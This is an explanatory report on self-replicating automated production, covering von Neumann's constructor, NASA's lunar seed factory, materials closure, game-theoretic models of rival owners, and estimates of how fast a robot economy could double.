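# Self-replicating automated production: when competing owners keep it cooperative and when it becomes dangerous

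## What a self-replicating production system is

A self-replicating production system is a set of automated mines, power plants and factories that can produce all or nearly all of the equipment for building more of itself, with little or no human labour. Ordinary industry also makes its own equipment, but it needs workers to do so. Steelworks supply toolmakers, whose machines go into the next steelworks. If machines did all the work, a shortage of workers would no longer limit growth. *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes a loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. The "explosion" is the rapid rise in physical output that would follow.

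Nobody has built a complete self-replicating production system. Mathematicians took up the idea in the 1940s and space engineers around 1980, and artificial intelligence researchers have lately returned to it. Much of the worry is about how competing owners would use such systems. If several companies or states had them, they might hold back, trade and keep their factories working for people, or each might fear falling behind and put everything into growth and weapons. In this report, a system is cooperative if it keeps producing for the people its owner built it to serve and stays within limits its owner has accepted on what it may do to others. It is dangerous if its output goes into weapons, seizing resources or expanding at the expense of people or rival owners. Because there is no working system to observe, the evidence on either outcome consists of models, engineering estimates and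 historical comparisons.

### Copying with help from the surroundings

Many things copy themselves in a weaker sense. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, describes Tierra, a system from the early 1990s in which the ecologist Tom Ray let small programs compete for memory and processor time to copy themselves. It also covers Robert Morris's worm, which spread across the Internet in November 1988. Such software multiplies only on computers that somebody else has built and powers, and it makes no new computers however many times it copies itself.

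Robots that assemble robots come closer to self-replication, but how much closer depends on what they start with. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, give an extreme case in which a row of robots is complete except for one fuse each. A working robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which then works too. In a sense the robot has reproduced, though some other factory did nearly all the work. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe a less trivial version at a plant that the Japanese manufacturer Fanuc opened in 1998. There, a two-armed robot assembles smaller robots, and another part of the plant assembles larger ones automatically. They count these robots as effectively self-replicating, "given parts", but the motors, chips, steel and electricity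 all come from outside.

In a 1967 article, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse used the word *Rahmen*, or frame, for all the raw materials, energy, information, prefabricated parts and tools that a replicator must get from its surroundings. A replicator with a simpler frame is more autonomous, so replication is a matter of degree. Freitas and Gilbreath suggest measuring it by the length of the shortest program that can carry out the copying. If copying only requires inserting a fuse, the program is short. A factory that starts from bare lunar soil would need up to about 10<sup>12</sup> bits by their estimate, roughly a hundred times what they count in the human genome. A self-replicating production system is near the demanding end of this scale, and it must make useful goods as well as copies of itself.

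### Von Neumann's constructor

For a long time it was unclear whether a machine could copy itself, even in principle. A common objection was that the machine would have to carry a description of itself to build a copy. The description would be part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end.

The mathematician John von Neumann disposed of the objection in the late 1940s. His machine has a builder, a copier, a controller and a description, usually pictured as a tape, and it uses the description twice:

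1. The controller starts the builder, which reads the tape as instructions and assembles a new builder, copier and controller from the parts around it.
2. The controller starts the copier, which duplicates the tape mark by mark without interpreting any of it.
3. The controller inserts the duplicate into the new machine and switches it on.

The tape has to describe only the builder, the copier and the controller. It doesn't have to describe itself, which would lead to an infinite regress, because the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. Living cells similarly read their DNA to make proteins and separately copy it for the daughter cell. Von Neumann had the scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA. Any change to a machine's tape, accidental or deliberate, passes to all of that machine's descendants, which matters once many such machines compete.

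Von Neumann described a physical version only informally, as a machine that moves about in a sea of spare parts, picks one up, checks it against the tape, and attaches it if it is the right part or throws it back if not. His rigorous version used an abstract grid of cells, each in one of 29 states, and he showed that a pattern in such a grid can construct a copy of itself. Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili published the first full computer implementation in 1995, on a slightly modified grid.

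The logic is therefore sound, but it leaves the industrial problem almost entirely unsolved. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that von Neumann's machine operates in a universe stocked with exactly the parts it needs. A production system has to mine raw materials and make its parts from them.

### NASA's lunar seed factory

For the 1980 study, a team spent ten weeks at the University of Santa Clara trying to work out what the digging would involve. The team produced two designs for a factory on the Moon that could expand without workers.

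A self-replicating production system is a unit that copies itself. It mines and refines material and makes parts from it. The parts go either to a "universal constructor", which builds another complete unit, or to a production facility, which makes goods for export. In one growth plan, each unit builds three copies, then permanently stops copying and switches to production. After three generations there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 units.

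The other design is a factory that grows outwards. None of its many specialised machines can copy itself, but together they can make every machine on the site. Freitas and Merkle compare the copying unit to an organism and call the growing version the factory model. The difference affects ownership, because copied units can be separated and end up with different owners, each unit still able to reproduce, whereas a growing factory stays in one place under one central computer. Freitas and Gilbreath asked who would own the offspring if a machine leased from one country reproduced in another. The two designs overlap, since a growing factory could also build a new seed and send it elsewhere.

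The growing factory is the better-known design. It would begin as a 100-ton seed, very roughly the payload of four Apollo missions. Robots unpack it into a disc 120 metres across. Five paving robots melt the soil into slabs of basalt for a floor, and mining robots strip the ground in a ring around the edge. Chemical plants separate the soil into elements, a fabrication section casts and cuts parts, and an assembly section turns the parts into machines, all beneath a roof of solar cells. The slag goes back into the inner side of the pit, the paving robots cover it, and the disc widens. Freitas and Gilbreath estimate the seed's mass like this:

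| Part of the seed | Estimated mass (tons) |
|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Fabrication | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly, storage and repair | 6.1–7.2 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Solar roof | 22 |
| Total | 63–146 |

The seed would draw about 1.7 megawatts and make 100 tons of its own components in a working year, enough for one copy of itself. In the study's growth table, a working year spans two calendar years.

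These are loose engineering estimates. The team picked the 100 tons and the one-year copying time as trial values, then checked whether a plausible list of equipment could fit them. The estimate for the chemical plant alone varies fivefold. Freitas and Gilbreath call the design a proof of principle and its numbers crude. The finding that a seed cannot shrink indefinitely does look solid. Acid-leaching plants stop scaling normally below about a ton, and the two in the design are already close to that limit at 1.25 tons each.

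### Closure and vitamin parts

Whether the seed could copy itself depends on closure, the share of its parts, materials and energy that a system can produce for itself. Freitas and Gilbreath divide the problem into matter, energy and information. A factory that has every machine it needs but no means of controlling them is still incomplete. The factory must also make enough of each part, and make it fast enough.

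Every machine needs other machines to make it, so full closure is possible only if the list of parts to be made eventually ends. Suppose a design starts with *N* kinds of part, and making each kind requires an average of *m* further kinds that are not yet on the list. The total is *N*(1 + *m* + *m*² + …), which is finite only if *m* is below 1. It then equals *N*/(1 − *m*), so an average of 0.5 doubles the original list and an average of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. The world economy shows that a closed set of machines exists, at least with people operating them, but the study could not determine how small such a set could be.

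Materials raise a similar difficulty, and here there are numbers. Freitas and Zachary (1981) define an extraction ratio for each chemical element, the kilograms of soil a factory must process to get enough of that element for one kilogram of product:

*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*)

*O* is the element's share of the product, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the fraction that the process recovers, assumed to be 0.93. Lunar soil is about 13% iron, so a machine that is half iron needs about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. Chlorine makes up only about 26 parts per million of the soil, so a product that was only 0.1% chlorine would need 42 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, ten times as much.

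The scarcest ingredient therefore determines how much raw material full independence requires. For the lunar factory, built from 18 elements, complete materials closure takes 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. For a mixture of 84 elements modelled on American industry, it takes 2,984 kilograms. In every case Freitas and Zachary examined, however, closure passes 90% at between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. The last tenth takes far more soil than the rest, and they conclude that importing it may be cheaper.

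Engineers use the term "vitamin parts" for components that a self-replicating system needs in order to replicate but must import because it cannot make them. Typical examples are microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. Earlier studies of space manufacturing estimated the imported share at 4 to 10% by mass, but the factories they studied made goods and did not copy themselves.

A more recent design shows how a machine could make most of its own weight and still depend on outside supplies. In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024), Carl Feynman proposes a metal shed one metre on each side, full of small machine tools and robot arms, that would build another shed like itself. He calls it an Autofac, after Philip K. Dick's 1955 story about automatic factories that keep running after a war, and the name is now used for machines of this sort. By weight, Feynman's machine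 needs 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including all the electronics. Later generations might smelt their own steel, but each new machine would still need a "starter pack" of about a kilogram.

Whoever supplies that kilogram can limit how many machines the owner builds. If the supplier ships a thousand packs a month, the owner gets at most a thousand new machines a month, however many machines are available to build them. Growth is then linear instead of exponential, at a rate the supplier sets. A stockpile helps a small owner much more than a large one, since an owner with a million machines needs another million packs to double again. If the supplier cuts off the packs, the existing machines can keep working, at least until they need spare parts. Feynman's design also depends on an AI in a distant data centre to run the sheds, and losing the connection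 to it would stop the existing machines too.

Such a hold may not last, because the owner may find a second supplier or learn to make the part. Freitas and Gilbreath considered selling "mule" factories that lack something essential for replication, and predicted a black market in kits to restore it. Chips, however, are hard to learn to make. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* (2026), a study of how fast an economy run by robots could expand, notes that robots and silicon chips need much longer supply chains than energy or bulk materials, and might limit growth more tightly. A small system will probably depend on outside suppliers for a long time, but one the size of a large national economy might not, and its owner would then have one less reason to stay on good terms with the neighbours.

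### Restraint and expansion as a game

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help us reason about those neighbours. A game has players, the options open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values the outcome of each combination of options. An equilibrium, as the mathematician John Nash defined it, is a combination from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice, though the outcome may not be good for any of them.

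Take two factory owners, A and B. Each chooses between restraint, which means growing more slowly or arming less than they could, and expansion. If both show restraint they live well side by side, and each gets 4. If both expand, much of their output goes into guarding against the other and each gets 2. An owner who shows restraint while the other expands falls hopelessly behind and gets 0. What remains is the payoff to an owner who expands against a restrained rival. Suppose the lead is worth more than peaceful coexistence, say 5. That makes the game a prisoner's dilemma (A's payoff comes first in each cell):

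| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B expands |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A expands | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 5 by expanding and 4 by restraining. If B expands, A gets 2 by expanding and 0 by restraining. A therefore does better by expanding in either case, and so does B. Both expand and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had restrained. A promise to restrain doesn't change this by itself, since an owner who believes the other's promise still does better by breaking their own. Mutual restraint is therefore unstable in a single play, but it can be stable in repeated play if each owner can respond to the other's defection soon enough.

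Now change one number. Suppose that expanding against a restrained rival brings only 3, perhaps because the rival stops trading. The result is a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a hare alone:

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B expands |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A expands | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by restraining and 3 by expanding, so A does best to restrain too. The same holds for B, so mutual restraint is stable even if they play only once and nobody enforces anything. Unfortunately, mutual expansion is also stable, because an owner who expects the other to expand gets 2 by expanding and 0 by restraining.

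Whether A should restrain depends on the probability *p* that A assigns to B restraining. With the payoffs in the table, restraint brings A 4*p* on average, and expansion brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*. Restraint is better only when *p* exceeds two thirds. An owner who is 60% sure that the other will restrain should therefore expand, even though both would prefer mutual restraint and neither wants to cheat. If the owner left behind gets −4 instead of 0, the required confidence rises to six sevenths, about 86%.

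The payoffs are invented, and nobody has measured them for real owners. There would also be more than two real owners, and they would choose among many degrees of expansion. Still, the tables show that the same two owners can face either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on how much a one-sided lead is worth. Vitamin parts affect that value. An owner who needs the rival's chips would lose them by turning on the rival, which lowers the payoff for a one-sided lead from 5 towards 3. An owner with full closure would not face this loss.

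### Three senses of stability

Stability in these tables means that neither owner gains by being the only one to stop cooperating. This describes only relations between owners, but people who ask whether a world of self-replicating factories would be stable often mean something else.

Self-replicating production systems undergo selection if they grow at different rates and pass those differences on to their copies, as von Neumann's machine does with its tape. This requires no bad intentions. For example, two owners can faithfully keep a pact of restraint while a third, who never joined, grows faster and ends up with most of the world's industry. The pact then covers only a small part of that industry, even though neither member broke it.

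Or they may be asking whether production will keep serving people. Even if owners were at peace and had no faster rival in sight, their factories could come to supply mostly one another. Dick's story has all three troubles. It starts with this last one, when the trucks still bring the milk and nobody can get the factories to stop. The survivors then set neighbouring factories to fight over scarce materials, and later discover that a ruined one has been launching seeds for new factories.

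## How fast automated production could copy itself

An owner who defects, by breaking an agreed or expected restraint, gains ground until the others respond effectively. The size of the lead depends on how long that takes and how fast production can grow. In an economy that doubles every 25 years, a defector who grows for six months while an equally large rival does not grow ends up 1.4% larger. If production doubles every year, the defector ends up 41% larger. If it doubles every five weeks, the defector ends up about 37 times as large as the rival. Davidson and Hadshar study the speed of an industrial explosion partly because a fast one could quickly give the leading state a decisive economic and military advantage.

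Estimates of how long a system needs to double its productive capacity (its doubling time) range from days to about three years. They all come from models and engineering arithmetic, and much of the variation is because they leave out different things.

### The von Neumann growth rate

The most detailed estimates use a method developed by John von Neumann, who also designed the self-copying machine. He worked out how fast an economy could grow with given production methods if it reinvested all its output, a figure now called the von Neumann growth rate. Economists can calculate it from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. Wassily Leontief created the tables in the 1930s, and American military planners later used them to study how fast industry could remobilise for war.

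Let *v* be the list of every industry's yearly output. The calculation needs three tables, each with a column for every industry:

- *A* gives the inputs that the industry uses up per unit of output, such as the steel in a car.
- *B* gives the capital it must own per unit of yearly output, such as machines and buildings.
- *D* gives the capital it must replace each year, per unit of output, because of wear.

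If consumers take nothing, all output goes to these uses and to new capital. An economy growing at a rate *g* must add *g* times its existing capital each year, so

*v* = *Av* + *Dv* + *gBv*

which rearranges to

(*I* − *A* − *D*)<sup>−1</sup>*Bv* = (1/*g*)*v*

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. The equation means that the matrix on the left only rescales *v*, by a factor of 1/*g*, called an eigenvalue. A matrix can have several eigenvalues, but for tables like these the largest belongs to a mix of industries in which no output is negative, and this mix can sustain the fastest growth. The von Neumann growth rate is therefore 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue.

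In a hypothetical example, an economy has two industries, one making materials and the other making machines. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

| Needed per dollar of yearly output | Materials industry | Machine industry |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used up (*A*) | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Machines used up as parts (*A*) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Materials held as capital (*B*) | 0 | 0 |
| Machines held as capital (*B*) | 1.00 | 0.50 |

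The largest eigenvalue is 0.80/0.62, or 1.290, so *g* is 0.775 a year. The doubling time is ln 2/*g*, or 0.89 years, just under eleven months.

Tracking the goods gives the same growth rate. In the fastest-growing mix, the industries produce $2.00 of machines for every $1.00 of materials. The materials industry uses $0.20 of the materials and the machine industry uses the other $0.80. Of the $2.00 of machines, $0.25 goes into products as parts. The two industries together hold $2.00 of machines, and another $0.20 replaces those that wear out. The remaining $1.55 adds to the $2.00 stock, so it grows 77.5% a year.

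If the owner in this example gives half the spare machines to consumers, *g* falls to 0.39 and doubling takes 21 months. If every machine runs twice as many hours without wearing out sooner, each industry needs only half as many machines, and doubling takes five months. A delay between making a machine and putting it to work slows growth. With a delay of half a year, *g* satisfies *g* = 0.775*e*<sup>−*g*/2</sup>, so *g* is 0.58 and doubling takes 14 months.

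### Estimates from American industry

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, made the same calculation for 398 American industries in a 2026 series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He assumes that robots and AI do all the work but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017, the year of the latest detailed tables. The table below converts his growth rates into doubling times in months. Each row adds a cost to those included in the row above.

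| Costs included | Current use of plant | Full production | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing | 15 | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction delays | 18 | 15 | 14 | 9 |
| Consumption | 36 | 28 | 26 | 15 |

The columns differ in how intensively the plants run. "Full production" means every machine runs throughout the factory's existing shifts. "Emergency" means running around the clock, as in wartime, with stops only for maintenance and tool changes. The last column assumes no stops and is a theoretical maximum. Binder expects a robot economy to operate between the last two levels, which would give it a doubling time of 9 to 14 months if none of its output is consumed.

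Robots and computing add surprisingly little to the doubling time. A robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock at a job worth $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. The cost of computing is much less certain because it depends on how much processing power is needed to match a human brain, and plausible estimates span a factor of ten thousand. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, doubling under emergency conditions takes 18 months instead of 11. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, an essay on what follows once AI can do all human cognitive work, Binder (2026) writes that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly, but his own tables show a larger effect. Commenting under the name djbinder, he also accepts that computing a thousand times as expensive could slow growth considerably, though he expects the cost to fall quickly.

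Metals are a minor problem. Copper is the worst of the bulk metals. If the economy doubled in size, miners would be working ore with about 0.37% copper instead of today's 0.5%, and would need 1.4 times as much equipment per ton. Iron ore would hardly get worse, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Oil is a bigger problem, because the world has already used roughly half of its recoverable supply. Duplicating the world's present capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the remaining 1,500 billion barrels, and an economy five times today's size would need more than remains.

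The energy row in the table probably understates this problem, since it only doubles the capital needed for mining and drilling. Binder estimates that with fossil fuels replaced entirely, doubling under emergency conditions takes 17 months with nuclear power and 18 or 19 with solar panels and batteries, not counting construction delays. These figures already use the costs projected for 2030. An owner willing to burn coal and gas could grow noticeably faster than one who won't, at least for the first few doublings.

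For construction, the table assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The average wait is about half the building time because much of the material arrives late, so six months corresponds to about a year of building. Most factories take one to two years today, but Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish in three to six months. If the average wait for buildings were two years, doubling would take about 17 months even with no wait for equipment and no increase in mining costs.

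Consumption makes the largest difference, and the owner can choose how much to consume. The last row assumes a planner who weighs consumption now against more consumption later, using standard economic estimates of how people value the two. Binder's essay gives a simpler figure, a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. Consumption would also double every 20 months, so people could have both growth and rising living standards, and would choose only how soon living standards rise. Binder expects owners to reinvest more than half in order to keep up with one another.

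The result is not peculiar to the United States. Coarser tables for other rich countries give doubling times between 1.0 and 1.8 years with free labour, once Binder excludes Ireland and Britain, where the data are unreliable. The calculation assumes from the start a closed economy, one that makes its own chips, bearings and everything else without trade. It therefore gives no rate for an owner who still has to buy some of these from outside.

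### Starting from today's economy

In an economy growing at the maximum rate, construction would supply about 20% of output, compared with 5% today, and machinery would supply 17%, compared with 1%. Shifting industry to that mix would take time.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the changeover while holding consumption at its present level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, but energy output grows more slowly because power plants need a lot of capital and there is little spare output to redirect. Working around the clock, the economy takes 2.4 years to double its energy output, or about four years with realistic construction times. With half of output reinvested and an average delay of six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the next takes 2.3. Converting existing buildings and machines saves a few months at most, since most are already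 in use or, like houses, can't help make machines.

In this model, an owner gains no early advantage over rivals by reinvesting more than about 70% of output, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster, though the extra investment helps later. In a simplified version of the model, a country that puts 13% of its national income into a fully automated sector doubles its total output in about five years. With only 0.1%, doubling still takes only about twelve years, because the sector grows mostly by itself. A small programme, including a latecomer's, could thus become very large before its cost stood out in a national budget.

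The calculations so far assume that production methods stay fixed, which is pessimistic because people designed today's factories around expensive human workers. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers what happens if owners can choose again among current and past methods. Dropping offices, staff lunches and driver's cabs, which they no longer need, raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year. Owners can also build flimsier equipment. If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold over the life of a 30-year machine, so there is little point in making the machine last.

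If robots are cheap, some old methods also become attractive again, and a steel mill with more labour and less machinery is the better one to copy. Since 1947 American industry has steadily replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed for each unit of output. The von Neumann growth rate of the American economy has more than halved over that time.

Combining these factors, Binder estimates a maximum rate of between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months. The saving on offices is the most certain part of the estimate. The limits on how flimsy equipment can get are estimates by the AI model Claude that aren't based on measurements, and Binder calls them ballpark figures.

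Construction delays matter more at these speeds. If the machines in the two-industry example each produced ten times the surplus but still took six months to come into use, the growth rate would rise only about fourfold, from 0.58 to about 2.4. Beyond a certain point, an owner gains more by shortening the construction delay than by improving the machines.

### Smaller machines and faster stages

Much shorter doubling times come from making the machines small. In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, Carl Feynman starts from an estimate that a machinist would need about a year to make all the tools in a machine shop. His one-metre shed contains tools a fifth of the normal size. If a cutting tool moves at the same speed but has only a fifth of the distance to travel, it finishes in a fifth of the time. The shed also never sleeps, which makes it four times as fast, but Feynman assumes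 that its robot arms are clumsy and take twice as long as a person. The copying time is therefore

1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year

or about five weeks. At that rate one shed becomes a thousand in a year and a billion in three.

Commenting on Binder's third part, Feynman points out that his own figure for a full-sized workshop with human staff was also about a year, and that most of the difference between their estimates comes from the size of the machines. The small sheds can still make full-sized products by first building larger versions of themselves. But Binder's estimate includes the mines, steelworks, power plants and chip factories, while Feynman's covers only a workshop that gets its steel, electricity and vitamin parts from elsewhere. The workshop, as the last step, could copy itself in as little as five weeks if the earlier steps kept up. A steel mill can't shrink in the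 same way, because a small batch of molten steel loses heat too fast.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the speed of replication to change in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, using cameras and sensors to monitor the work, advising each worker and coordinating whole factories. They estimate that this could raise output about tenfold, with a factor of two from better individual work, three from better-run firms and two from office workers moving to manual jobs. People can deliver this gain only once, but it could come early because it needs no new robots.

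In the second stage robots replace the workers and begin to build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate an initial doubling time of about a year in two ways:

- American manufacturing produces about half the value of its physical capital each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Running day and night roughly makes up for the costs this leaves out, and better management by AI could cut the time by a factor of two to four.
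- A $100,000 robot doing the work of six ordinary labourers would earn its price in five months. Having to build new factories quickly, instead of renting existing ones, stretches this to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour brings it back to a year or less.

The agreement with Binder is weaker support than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method, and they put less weight on the second.

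Growth then speeds up as robots become cheaper to make. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Suppose it takes three, starting from a doubling time of one year. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, the three after that take nine months, and so on. The infinite series adds up to six years. Real growth would hit a physical limit before then, but the doubling time might still fall from a year to a few weeks in less than six years.

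The final stage is nanotechnology, with machines small enough to copy themselves in days or weeks. This estimate is based on animals: rats can double in number in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. These animals show that complicated things can reproduce quickly, but not that anything so quick could also build a power plant, so the estimate is best read as a rough upper limit on speed.

### Robots in 2026

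Robots are far from doubling every year by their own labour. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) starts from about 10,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, since no reliable worldwide series exists, and it excludes factory arms and other specialised machines. Davidson and Hadshar wrote in 2025 that the most recent doubling in the number of robots of all kinds had taken six years.

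Zaccone and colleagues separate two kinds of growth that a simple sales curve would combine. In direct growth, factories run by people make robots without needing help from existing robots. In replicative growth, existing robots help make new ones, so the number made each year depends on how many there already are. They class today's humanoid production as direct and set replicative growth to zero in their main scenario. They found no production data from which to estimate it, so the share of robot-building that robots do, the most telling number for this subject, is unknown.

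Their main scenario ends with a billion humanoids in 2050, a figure taken from a market forecast. If the trend continued, there would be about 4 billion in 2100, compared with 10.2 billion people. Forecasts differ widely even for 2030. The scenario has about 630,000 humanoids in that year, while the research group Epoch AI estimated that factories might be making 5 to 15 million a year by then if demand surged. Binder uses Epoch AI's estimate as a check on his own.

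A stock of robots can sustain its own growth only if each robot helps to make more than one successor before it wears out. This means that *r*/δ must be above 1, where *r* is the number of new robots that each working robot adds per year and δ is the fraction of robots that retire each year. If robots last ten years, *r* has to exceed 0.1. In the full model, *r* can rise or fall as robots become more numerous, because a bigger robot industry might work better or might run short of materials. The lifespan of the robots is among the uncertain quantities that matter most.

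As a deliberately extreme test, Zaccone and colleagues also ask how fast the number of humanoids would have to grow from 2025 to match the human population by 2050. The answer is 73.5% a year, which is slightly slower than the growth of Binder's automated economy under emergency conditions with construction delays included. Zaccone and colleagues extend today's human-run manufacturing, while Binder starts after full automation, so they disagree about whether and when replicative growth starts.

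### Three objections

Binder's calculation cannot settle that, because it assumes full automation from the start. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), remarked that the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Critics have raised three main doubts about whether real production could reach such speeds.

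**Vitamin parts account for most of the value.** A commenter on Feynman's post objected that weight is the wrong measure, because working steel is easy and adds little value, while most of the effort goes into the starter pack of vitamin parts. Feynman agreed that these parts are far more valuable per kilogram, but replied that he had taken the proportions by weight from the American economy. That supports his figure for weight but doesn't answer the objection, since making the packs requires much of the rest of industry.

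The difficulty of making chips affects Binder's estimate less, because it counts value and includes the chip factories. Writing as djbinder, he argues that semiconductors are only a small share of the capital needed, and that an economy can make up for slow production by building more plants. He adds that he hasn't looked into it in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside one of his broader industries. His argument holds for an economy that already has a complete chip industry and knows how to copy it. Few countries and no single company meet those conditions, so most owners would still depend on a supplier.

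Knowing how to copy automated production may be the harder part. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy Lee about when AI and robots could maintain and expand themselves without people. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in the heads of specialists who know how to set up one particular machine. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is so profitable, and that capable systems could recover the rest by trial and error.

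**Some tasks resist automation.** Lee expects robots to do 99% of many jobs and still need a person for the last 1%. Binder replies that if people must still do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen can move to it, and production can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. At one doubling a year, that growth would take a little over four years, and he expects AI to have learned the missing task by then.

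The arithmetic is right if people can go where the work is. Lee points out that the jobs left for people are scattered, so a mine in Chile, for example, may need someone on site with the right skills. Moving workers takes time, which would slow the early doublings. But neither point rules out the first several doublings, which would be enough to upset a balance between rivals.

Lee worries about a robot whose elbow motor fails every week. A robot doing $30-an-hour work around the clock earns about $5,000 a week, so if the weekly repair costs more than that, the robot is worth nothing, whatever its purchase price. Binder's six-week payback assumes that robots keep running. Cotra thinks the main weakness of today's humanoids is their control, which better AI would fix, rather than their bodies. If Lee is right about the bodies, fixing the robots would also take years of ordinary engineering.

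**Deployment is slow.** Lee's example is Starship, whose small delivery robots already worked well when he visited them at an American university. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but the robots still weren't everywhere. He thinks going from a good humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion reliable robots would take 10 to 20 years. He gives fully self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within 20 years, while Cotra thinks it more likely than not within 10 years.

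Binder replies that slow adoption delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it. He also argues that AI workers would spread faster than cars or trains did, because employers would find them more like newly arrived skilled staff than a new kind of machine. Starship is a weak guide in one respect, since its delivery robots don't build more robots and its profit margins were thin. But Lee's timetable covers factories, permits and maintenance, all of which an owner has to deal with before robots can build anything.

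A delay changes little between rivals unless it holds some up more than others. If regulation or a shortage of parts sets one country back by two years while its neighbour's output doubles annually, the neighbour's output will have quadrupled by the time the first country starts.

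## Why competitors reinvest instead of holding back

A country can also fall behind without any attack or broken promise, if it chooses to consume its output while a rival reinvests. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of two countries that start at equal size and could each grow at 0.8 a year. One reinvests all its output and grows at that rate, while the other reinvests half and grows at 0.4. After two years the first has grown by a factor of *e*<sup>1.6</sup>, or 4.95, and the second by a factor of *e*<sup>0.8</sup>, or 2.23, so the first produces 2.2 times as much. After five years it would produce 7.4 times as much.

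Damon Binder concludes that competition makes restraint unstable, a point he also discussed in an interview with the research group Forethought. Firms compete for market share, countries for power and individuals for position. When capital doubles in a year or so, whoever invests most can overtake the others within a few years. Binder also argues that an automated economy could outproduce its rivals in every kind of weapon without needing workers, so a small population would no longer limit a country's firepower. A country that reinvests less so that its citizens can live better may therefore leave them less secure.

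Rivalry is only part of the pressure, because reinvesting would pay even for an owner with no rivals. At 0.8 a year, an owner who waits one year has 2.2 times as much to consume. Economists model this choice with a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey, in which a planner picks the growth rate

*g* = (*r* − ρ)/η

Here *r* is the fastest possible growth rate, ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is small, the planner reinvests about 1/η of output. Binder cites a survey of more than 200 economists whose most common answer for η was 1 and whose average was 1.35. The planner reinvests nearly everything if η is 1 and about three quarters of output if η is 1.35. An owner who reinvests three quarters grows at 0.6 a year, and a rival who reinvests everything is 1.5 times as large after two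 years. People today consume about four fifths of what they produce, so either kind of pressure would greatly increase reinvestment.

### Countries that would allow it

A government could limit growth by law, for example by restricting robots. Binder thinks regulation would slow an industrial explosion but probably not stop it, because an automated economy could grow almost anywhere. If one American state bans the robots, the factories will be built in a neighbouring state, which will collect the profits. If the United States gives them up and China doesn't, China will soon have a far larger industrial base. If both countries give them up, they will still have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology, and Binder expects at least one to accept it.

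This argument depends largely on how many countries could build such an economy. If 20 could, and each independently has a 95% chance of abstaining, the chance that all 20 abstain is only 36%.

A small country without such a ban isn't an immediate threat, though. If it starts with 0.5% of world output and grows at 0.8 a year while nobody else grows at all, it takes 6.6 years to match the rest of the world combined. It also needs chips and other "vitamin" parts that it can't make itself, and its suppliers can withhold them. Other countries would have years to respond, although their easiest response would be to lift their own bans.

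Investors could shorten that time. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell points out that capital moves between countries mainly through new investment, so the faster capital grows, the faster it can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its taxes, and the investor puts all new money into the other. The low-tax country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as its neighbour after around a decade if returns are 5% a year, and in less than a year if they are 100%. Robots also make capital easier to move, because a factory no longer has to be near skilled workers. Trammell is writing about taxes, but any rule that costs owners money would have a similar effect.

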